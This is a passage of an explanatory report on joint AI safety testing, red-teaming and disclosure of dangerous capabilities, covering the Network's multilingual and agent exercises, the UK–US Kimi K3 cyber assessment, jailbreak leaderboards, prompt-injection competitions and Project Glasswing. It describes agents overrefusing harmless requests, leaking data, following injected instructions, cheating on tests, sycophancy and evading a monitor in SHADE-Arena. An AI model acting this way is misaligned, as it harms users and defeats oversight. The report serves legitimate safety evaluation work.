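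UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a test of two models as agents in nine languages, with two other models as judges. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. UK AISI also mentions a rate of about 99% from an earlier exercise with conversational tasks, but the difference does not show that safety fell.

The 99% appears to be the best result for any combination of model and risk. The corresponding figure for agents is 60 to 70%. The averages in the language exercise, 85.1% and 73.7%, are a fairer comparison for the overall agent results, but still a rough one because the models and topics differed.

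The rules for passing also differed. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it couldn't operate the tools. Some failures therefore reflect excessive caution or incompetence, and a more skilled agent could score higher without being less willing to do harm. To expose basic problems, the exercise also used a simple setup with few guardrails.

Finally, the sample was small. The datasets that Seah and colleagues list total 158 tasks per language, so chance alone could move a rate near 57% by about eight points either way. UK AISI concludes only that the results may indicate greater safety problems with agents, which seems about right.

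The judges were less reliable than in the language exercise. On average, one disagreed with the human graders on 23% of tasks and the other on 28%, and both were more lenient than the humans in most languages. The human graders could consult the judges' verdicts, so independent graders might have disagreed with the judges more often.

#### The cyber strand

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models, whose names they withheld, on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. They all began with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed some settings to see how the results differed.

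Raising the temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. UK AISI warned that this might not be true of more capable models, and within months newer models were benefiting from far larger budgets. An institute that had adopted 2.5 million tokens as an international standard would soon have been underestimating what frontier models could do.

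The institutes also read the transcripts and found that the models had run into faults in the virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in another way, which a stronger model would probably have found. But the faults may have lowered the scores, and the institutes could not have detected them from pass rates alone.

#### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) traces each member's role in the three exercises. The leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any exercise. Kenya took on more of the design over time. In the language exercise it graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and for the agent exercise it wrote ten fraud tasks with their own tools, but Singapore ran those tasks and set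 the scoring rules.

Canada's position shows that national wealth doesn't fully explain the division of roles. It's unclear from the published documents whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had no alternative. An institute that only grades transcripts can't repeat the test when another government raises an alarm, so it has to trust the result.

The division of labour may also hide errors. Adan and colleagues note that the judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice this in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the judges. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one strand. This would cost more, but more institutes in the Network could then check one another's work.

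### Two institutes, two test environments

In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up on the agent exercise, where agents had struggled to handle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The new test used 12 routine office and personal tasks, such as preparing files for a new employee or processing a refund. Baek, Noh and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that none of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely. Often an agent finished the job but looked up more information than it needed or sent information to the wrong person.

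The two institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main features of the agent, but each built its own test environment. This makes the test a better check than if both had used the same software, because a fault in one environment is less likely to be in the other. It also makes differences between their results harder to explain, since the agents worked with different tools and simulated users.

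The scoring dealt with two weaknesses of the earlier exercises. The institutes asked the judge 5 to 15 specific questions about each task, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password that programs use), instead of asking whether the agent had leaked anything sensitive. They also distinguished safe behavior from failure to do the task. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the judge marks that question as not applicable. If eight of ten safety questions were not applicable and the agent passed the other two, its safety score would be 100% based on only two questions. Baek and colleagues therefore also counted how often questions were not applicable.

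Most of the tools were local copies, but the messaging service Slack was real, and people in the workspace could see anything an agent posted there. The incidents that AI companies and UK AISI disclosed over the following months are a reason to be more careful about connecting test agents to live services.

### Britain and America test particular models

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, they published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, the day before the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. They published another, of OpenAI's o1, on 18 December. Unlike the Network, the two institutes tested new frontier models and identified them by name.

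The next joint evaluation on UK AISI's list came 19 months later and concerned Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before that date. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities, and with the best American models:

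| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not stated |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network | not stated | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 |

The second row shows 41 failures out of 41, so the true success rate on tasks like these is probably below about 7%. The single complete takeover shows that the model can do it, but one success in ten attempts is compatible with any rate from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

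The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. For the American models, the testers had to switch off safeguards that the public versions have.

This is the clearest joint warning so far, although the institutes didn't present it as one. They measured a dangerous capability, named the model and published before anyone could download it. But they compared Kimi K3 with other models and gave no alarm threshold, so readers learn that it trails the frontier but not whether it is dangerous enough to require action. The timing was also more useful to defenders than to anyone hoping to prevent the release, since four days is very little time to persuade a foreign company to change its plans.

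The institutes called the assessment preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. AISI intended to test Kimi K3 the same way as other open-weight models once its parameters were public, but had listed no such result by late October.

### Which of these tests could give a warning?

A joint test can warn of a new dangerous capability only if it measures that capability and people can tell which model has it. Most of the exercises were not meant to do this.

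| Test | Mainly measured | Could it warn? |
|---|---|---|
| Network pilot, 2024 | Test method | No |
| Network language exercise, 2025 | Safeguards and automated grading | No |
| Network agent exercise, fraud and leaks, 2025 | Safe behaviour and automated grading | No |
| Network agent exercise, cyber, 2025 | Test method, on hacking tasks | Not as published, since the models were anonymous |
| Singapore–Korea, 2026 | Careful handling of data | No |
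| UK–US, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | New models before release | Yes |
| UK–US, Kimi K3, 2026 | Cyber capability | Yes |

The fraud tasks are a borderline case, because an agent that failed one may have carried out a fraud from start to finish. But most of the tools were written to accept the agent's requests, so the result mainly shows that the agent was willing to commit fraud, and is weak evidence that it could deceive a real bank.

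Members of the Network could reply that common methods have to come first, and the pilot supports them. Three competent institutes got scores 9 points apart on an ordinary reading test, and a company accused of crossing a threshold would cite the lowest score. If the institutes had first disagreed like this over a biological weapons test, days before a release, they would have had to settle it under pressure. Public benchmarks and older models let ten governments practise without exposing secrets, and less experienced members learn how to test.

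This was a good argument for the pilot, but it has become weaker. The British and American institutes were already evaluating new models together in 2024, so they evidently saw no need to wait for all ten members to agree on a method. Methods that suit older models can also be wrong for newer ones, as the token limit was. The cyber strand came closest to a sensible compromise, because it developed its methods by testing models that anyone could already download on hacking tasks. The Network could do the same with each new generation of open-weight models and name the models it tests.

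To serve as an early warning, joint testing would also have to be faster. The full report on the agent exercise came out in January 2026, six months after the first results, and the one on the language exercise took eleven months. That delay is justified in a study of method, where thoroughness matters more, but six months is too long for a warning about cyber capabilities, which have an estimated doubling time of 4.7 months according to AISI. The assessment of Kimi K3 came a week after the model's release, but it covered far less.

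### The guidance of July 2026

Since the agent exercise, the Network has concentrated on agreeing how to test. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of consensus points the following February. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose beforehand and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that the US centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Britain, which coordinates the Network in 2026, led the work to turn the list into detailed guidance.

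The result, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), appeared in July, when the members met in Seoul. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a program or another model can grade. Much of its advice would have prevented problems in the exercises. It advises evaluators to start with a few trial runs, keep full logs, read the transcripts of failures and compare an automated judge with human graders on a representative sample. It also advises them to check their first scores against published ones, which would probably have exposed Singapore's parsing problem early.

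The guidance settles the pilot's disagreement over prompts by letting evaluators prompt models differently when they want to know the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Evaluators should still always grade different models by the same rules.

Evaluators should set aside 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final score and use most of the rest to improve prompts, so that they don't tune a model to the questions used to score it. This makes the final score less precise when the set is small. With 100 tasks, about 25 would be left for the final score, and chance could then move a result near 50% by about 20 points either way. NAAIMES acknowledges that the proportions are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

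The guidance has serious gaps for early warning. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, propensity tests, uplift trials and assessments that require experts, which are most of the methods that provide evidence about cyberattacks and biological weapons, though it refers readers to other publications for some of them. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so an institute cannot use it to decide which score should trigger an alarm.

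#### What the members have not settled

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the questions that remained open in February, including whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, an account of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. An institute can compare two models without a risk model, but it needs one to justify an alarm threshold, because otherwise nothing connects the score to the harm.

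Evaluators also have to decide what to share. Canada's institute argues that they should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive biological, chemical or cyber data and details of jailbreaks. Other institutes could then judge a warning, but they could not always repeat the test behind it unless governments exchanged the sensitive tasks privately.

The members also disagree about how flexible report templates should be. They have yet to work out how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and filters, and how evaluators with little money should set priorities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that, to set priorities, the French institute recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. Evaluators can then begin with a cheap test and go deeper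 if it finds something. The guidance does not settle whether running versions of a test that use less computation counts as good practice. Such versions are risky for early warning, for the same reason that low token caps are.

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues reported finding no joint exercise by the Network after the one on agents. The Network's members plan to agree on further best practices, focusing particularly on what agents can do.

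## Red-team exercises across companies and with outside testers

In a coordinated red-team exercise, people from more than one organisation attack the same models under agreed rules and report what they find to someone who can fix it. Most findings are weaknesses in a model's safeguards or behaviour. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 does not cover red-teaming, so companies, institutes and security firms have had to work out for themselves how to run these exercises.

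### Setting the rules

Organisers first have to choose the attackers. A company's own staff know the model well but tend to share its designers' assumptions. A large crowd tries things that a specialist would not think of, and software can repeat an attack thousands of times with little effort. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested models from four companies with attacks built from more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4.5, while 500 attacks assembled with expert guidance produced 385.

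Those figures also depend on what counts as a success. FAR.AI counted only "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain such as biological weapons. This threshold excludes flukes, but it also excludes any narrow attack that unlocks one very dangerous answer.

Other exercises use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or other material that an agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which attacks had to manipulate the agent without the user noticing.

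The organisers of that competition published the test environment and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not on any closed model. They withheld the other attacks from the public, but gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave UK AISI and CAISI the full set. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method without getting a working attack on a closed commercial model.

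An attack on one model often works on others, so a developer that announces a fix before its rivals know of the problem may lead attackers to target the rivals' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix them once they know. Anthropic had opened a channel a month earlier on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but only for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model.

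Merging duplicates takes judgement because two attacks may be worded differently but exploit the same flaw, or look alike but need separate repairs. FAR.AI counted 448 distinct universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, but it built them all by recombining the same few dozen techniques, so one repair might stop a large share of them. A developer can check by repairing one flaw and rerunning the other attacks, since any that stop working probably relied on the same flaw.

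Testers can also check a repair by replaying the original attack, but a developer can pass that check by blocking one particular wording. A better retest adds variations that the developer hasn't seen, along with harmless requests to find out whether the repair blocks legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set its filters for Fable 5 to block some benign cyber requests that look too much like dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" larger than for earlier models.

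### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests, and they exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the joint exercise. A version of Claude Opus 4 that doesn't refuse requests acted as the attacker. It invented scenarios and played the users in conversations with the model under test, about 1,000 of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, nearly always without information identifying the model under test.

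OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, and a simple, direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. The models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

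Neither company intended an exact comparison, and the tests weren't equally fair to both sets of models. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the unfamiliar tool format in about 6% of transcripts. One of OpenAI's tests was biased against its own models, because the company took attacks its red-teamers had developed against them and replayed those word for word on Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody was looking for.

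Even Anthropic's own tools gave conflicting results for o3. In a second experiment, another Claude agent chose its own lines of attack and investigated each model 50 times. This time o3 was no better than the Claude 4 models.

The exercise came too late to serve as an early warning because all six models were already on sale. OpenAI launched GPT-5, which neither company's tests covered, about three weeks before the reports came out. Bowman and colleagues expect such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising. They think companies can reach more testers by publishing their test materials.

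### Public competitions

An early large public exercise, supported by the White House, took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,000 people attacked language models from eight developers. Later competitions moved online and shifted from testing chatbots to testing agents.

In 2025 UK AISI and Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, published the results of a large red-team exercise in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts on 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules, for instance by giving someone unauthorised access to data or taking an illicit financial action.

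That is a success rate of about 3.3%, but attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 29% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. When the organisers turned the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 queries.

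The competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe drew 464 participants, who made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Agents may have become safer between the two competitions despite the nearly identical success rates, because the second used different models and scenarios and also required attackers to avoid the user's notice.

### Institutes as regular attackers

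UK AISI also repeatedly tests some developers' safeguards and privately reports the weaknesses to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have briefed the institute on their safeguards, so its testers start with knowledge that a criminal would have to acquire. If they can't break a safeguard, that is better evidence that it works than a failed attack by people who weren't briefed.

A continuing arrangement also allows proper retesting, because the same testers can attack the repaired version. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports since May, and that some had led to engineering fixes. The public learns little about such work beyond what the company chooses to publish. A competition produces better public evidence, but its participants usually can't see the filters or try a safeguard still in development.

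### Why the number of successes is a poor measure of risk

The 60,000 successes in the Gray Swan challenge came from 968 combinations of agent and scenario, an average of about 62 each. If twice as many people had taken part, the count would probably have been much higher, even though the agents and their flaws were the same. The count also gives trivial and disastrous breaches equal weight.

FAR.AI proposes measuring the cost of finding a jailbreak instead. It estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one on either model would cost more than $14,200.

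That last figure is less certain than it looks. If the failed search cost $14,200 and successes come at random, the average cost of a success could be as low as $4,700, at 95% confidence. That is still about 80 times the cost for Grok and 17 times the cost for Gemini. But the comparison covers only this set of known techniques, and someone with a new one might succeed cheaply.

According to WIRED, Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. The objection is fair, since cost measures how hard a safeguard is to break, not how much an attacker gains by breaking it.

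Rankings can also change with the kind of attack. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker in December with 17 benchmarks covering misuse, safeguards and the behaviour of agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection, which compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the least resistant, at 94.3%. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated on 62.8% of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

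### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework proposes a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and intends to try the framework on different jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. In the meantime, it advises against relying on the ratings.

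Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a method in which raters score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components. Capability gain and capability scope make up its severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The sum of severity and likelihood determines the rating, from low to critical, within limits set by the capability gain.

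The last two columns below score two invented jailbreaks, A and B:

| Component | 0 points | 3 points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by an expert | A novice can automate the task with little effort | 3 | 1 |
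| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | | | 9 | 5 |

A scores worse on the simple total, but it gives attackers only what they can already get elsewhere, so making it easier to find or use adds little danger. Capability gain therefore limits how high the overall rating can go. A scores zero for capability gain, so it falls outside the scale and is left to the company's usage policies and ordinary security practice. Capability gain also sets a minimum rating, so raters shouldn't dismiss B, which scores the full 3 points, merely because it is narrow and hard to find.

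The added risk from a jailbreak behaves more like a product than a sum. If the jailbreak adds no harm, the added risk is zero however many people can use the technique. Anthropic's draft scale, published in July 2026, applies the same idea by ending the scoring when a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain.

A jailbreak's rating can change even if the jailbreak does not. If a freely available model later does everything that B unlocks, B's capability gain falls from 3 to 0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

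The moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to repair first. It is less suitable for judging the industry as a whole, because an attacker's alternatives include other companies' poorly protected models. If one company's weak safeguards make a capability easy to obtain, jailbreaking a competitor's better-protected model gains the attacker less, so that jailbreak gets a lower rating. Every company's jailbreaks could then be rated low even though the capability was available to everyone.

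### When a jailbreak reveals a capability

To score capability gain, raters need to know what the model can do without its safeguards and what attackers can do without the model. They can't learn either from a jailbreak alone. A model that answers a forbidden question about weapons may give a wrong answer, and an agent that follows a hidden instruction to forward a confidential file has done something that takes no special skill.

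A red-team exercise reveals a dangerous capability only if the task requires one. Astra's attack on the hardened browser required one, as did SHADE-Arena, a test used in the 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI. In SHADE-Arena, a model does an ordinary job while trying to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Anthropic's test software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. They considered every model's success rate too low for acute concern.

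Jailbreaks matter most once a model has crossed a capability threshold in an evaluation, because the company may then be relying on safeguards to justify releasing it. A universal jailbreak, which would merely embarrass the company if the model were weak, then removes a reason for release.

### Does red-teaming mainly reassure?

A critic could say that these exercises do more to calm the public than to inform decisions. A company can advertise that thousands of people attacked its model without saying beforehand which result would delay a release. The 2025 exchange partly supports this criticism. OpenAI concluded that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and it pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which was already on the market. FAR.AI acknowledges that a model can meet its minimal standard for safeguards without being secure.

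The best reply is that failures are informative even when clean results are not. One working universal jailbreak shows that a safeguard can be broken, and the developer can act on it the same day. Outside comparisons also reveal differences between models that companies' own reports can obscure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows improvement but not whether the model is secure or how it compares with its competitors. Testers also sometimes publish results that reflect badly on their partners. Gray Swan developed 12 of its tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection.

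This reply is more convincing for regular testing by an institute, which has led to fixes, than for a one-off public event that tests models already on sale. A company could strengthen the reply by committing in advance not to release a model above a capability threshold while outside testers have a working universal jailbreak, and by letting those testers decide whether a fix has worked.

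## Passing a warning on and acting on it

A tester who finds a dangerous capability has to tell someone who can act on it, and the response has to work in the time left. These are premises 4 and 5 of the argument for early warning. A company can sometimes meet both conditions without outside help, as OpenAI did when it restricted its own work on Astra. But no AI company can repair a hospital's network or make DNA suppliers screen their orders, so many warnings have to reach people who have never seen the model.

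### A clearing house for capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a channel for such warnings in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, after interviewing 66 experts. It would cover capabilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, though some can also help defenders.

Their plan has three roles. Finders discover the capability. They may be the developer's own staff, hired evaluators, independent researchers or government testers. A coordinator, ideally a US government office, collects the reports, sorts them and passes the important ones to defenders, who respond. Defenders include the developer, the agencies responsible for a particular risk, companies that rent out computing power and, for a biological threat, companies that make DNA to order.

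The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public knowledge. That time lasts only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

O'Brien and colleagues found four gaps in the American system of 2024. The first was in evaluation, because tests could miss capabilities and nobody had agreed on which ones were dangerous. The second was in reporting. Companies feared leaks and bad publicity, many employees had signed non-disclosure agreements, and a researcher who got a model to infer nuclear secrets might be breaking the law. The third was in coordination, because no government office had both the job of coordinating and the staff to do it. The fourth was in defence, because no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as models that deceive people or act on their own. The plan mainly addresses the last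 three gaps and assumes that evaluations will improve.

The coordination gap has since widened. In 2024 American developers had to report some test results to the Commerce Department under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The requirement relied on a power that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. O'Brien and colleagues already doubted this legal basis and wanted Congress to write the duty into law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The closest federal substitutes are the voluntary framework of August 2026 and the voluntary incident practices of October 2026.

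#### What a report contains and who reads it

A report under the plan would identify the model and its developer, state how sensitive the information is, and fully describe the dangerous-capability tests and their results. It would also describe current and planned protections and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because a thief could use these to build a competing model.

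If the report leaves out the training data, the coordinator can't check whether a high score came from test answers in that data. The developer or an outside evaluator would have to check this and include the result in the report.

O'Brien and colleagues propose adapting, for triage, a method that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses for software flaws. Staff assess each flaw on factors such as its technical impact, how easily attackers could automate its use and its possible effect on public well-being. They then assign it one of four actions, from "Track" through "Track*" and "Attend" to "Act". An assigned action is more useful to a busy agency than a severity score out of ten.

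The categories only work if people understand them the same way. One reader might think "high" danger means ten expected deaths and another a thousand, so the plan calls for agreement on at least the order of magnitude. Staff would take reports from known evaluators first. They would refer a threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths to the president and the National Security Council, and send most other threats to a standing group of agencies for that type of risk.

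O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. $8 million a year is cheap for a national warning system, but it is four-fifths of the budget of CAISI, the American testing centre.

### How far the comparison with software flaws holds

The plan is modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling security flaws in software. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the maker has a fixed period, traditionally 90 days, to release a patch that fixes it. The finder then publishes the flaw whether or not the maker has fixed it. The secrecy protects users in the meantime, and the deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report.

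Parts of this carry over well to dangerous capabilities. People who find one need to know whom to tell, defenders benefit from hearing before attackers do, and a trusted go-between helps when the finder and the recipient of the warning don't know each other.

Dangerous capabilities differ from software flaws in how they can be fixed. A software flaw is a defect in one product that its maker can remove, but a capability usually isn't a defect, and the skill that makes a model dangerous may be the one customers pay for. A developer can train a model to refuse, filter its answers or withdraw it, but the weaknesses an attacker would exploit remain in thousands of computer systems or in the human immune system. Other developers will probably reach the same capability anyway.

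The finder of a software flaw chooses when to publish it, but the effective deadline for responding to a dangerous AI capability is the day someone careless or malicious gets a comparable model, and nobody knows that date in advance. A warning about a capability is also harder to keep secret, because a useful response may involve hundreds of organisations instead of one software maker.

Cybersecurity is the most favourable case for the plan because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that not every capability has a defensive use. They say that where defences are inadequate or impossible, early notice could instead let people limit the capability's development or spread.

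### A scenario and a real case

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their plan with an invented case. Partway through a training run, a company discovers through testing that its new model is far better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company reports this to the government coordinator, who passes it to CISA. CISA's experts verify the result, find it alarming and inform the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens the model's security and restricts its use.

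Over the following months, federal agencies and the company use the model to find flaws in systems across several sectors so that the systems' owners can patch them. A year later, a hostile state develops a model with similar skills and attacks American infrastructure, with minimal effect.

Something similar happened in April 2026, when Anthropic considered the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected defenders first. Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security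 groups.

The real case had no public coordinator. Anthropic was the finder, chose the defenders and organised the triage, for which it hired six outside security firms. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic was in continuing discussions with US officials about what the model could do. The warning also reached the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, who called bank chief executives to a meeting about the risks, according to Quartz (2026).

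A private coordinator can act quickly, but its choice of partners determines who gets protection. The first group had few partners from power, water and healthcare, the kind of infrastructure in the scenario. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, partly to cover these sectors (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Water and power companies in the second group therefore started eight weeks after the technology companies.

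#### What the defenders fixed

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software by 22 May. Some fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

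Anthropic publishes running totals for this open-source work, covering flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
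| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports.

That projection may be too pessimistic, because many of the reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and warns that these may include false positives. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But even if only half of the reports need a patch, clearing the backlog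 would take about 19 months.

The number of patches is in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Either figure could be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to search for those patches itself.

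These figures exclude the partners' own code, where the project may have done the most good. Companies that used a publicly available Claude model on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could assign paid staff to the work, while an open-source maintainer may be one volunteer who must be persuaded that each report is real.

Glasswing therefore satisfied premise 4 better than premise 5. The warning reached many of the right people, but finding the flaws was far easier than fixing them. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which means by June 2027 at the latest. At the rate of repair up to November, much of the open-source backlog would still be unfixed by then.

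Nobody yet knows whether the project has prevented attacks. VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic by November and found that attackers had exploited two of them. That could mean that the warning worked, that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers, or that attackers didn't yet have the tools to exploit them.

#### Secrecy and deadlines

Project Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reports that some had wanted this because they feared exposing unrepaired flaws or becoming targets. Critics pointed out that smaller organisations outside the programme remained unaware of dangers that large ones knew about. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Financial regulators had also privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's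 *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

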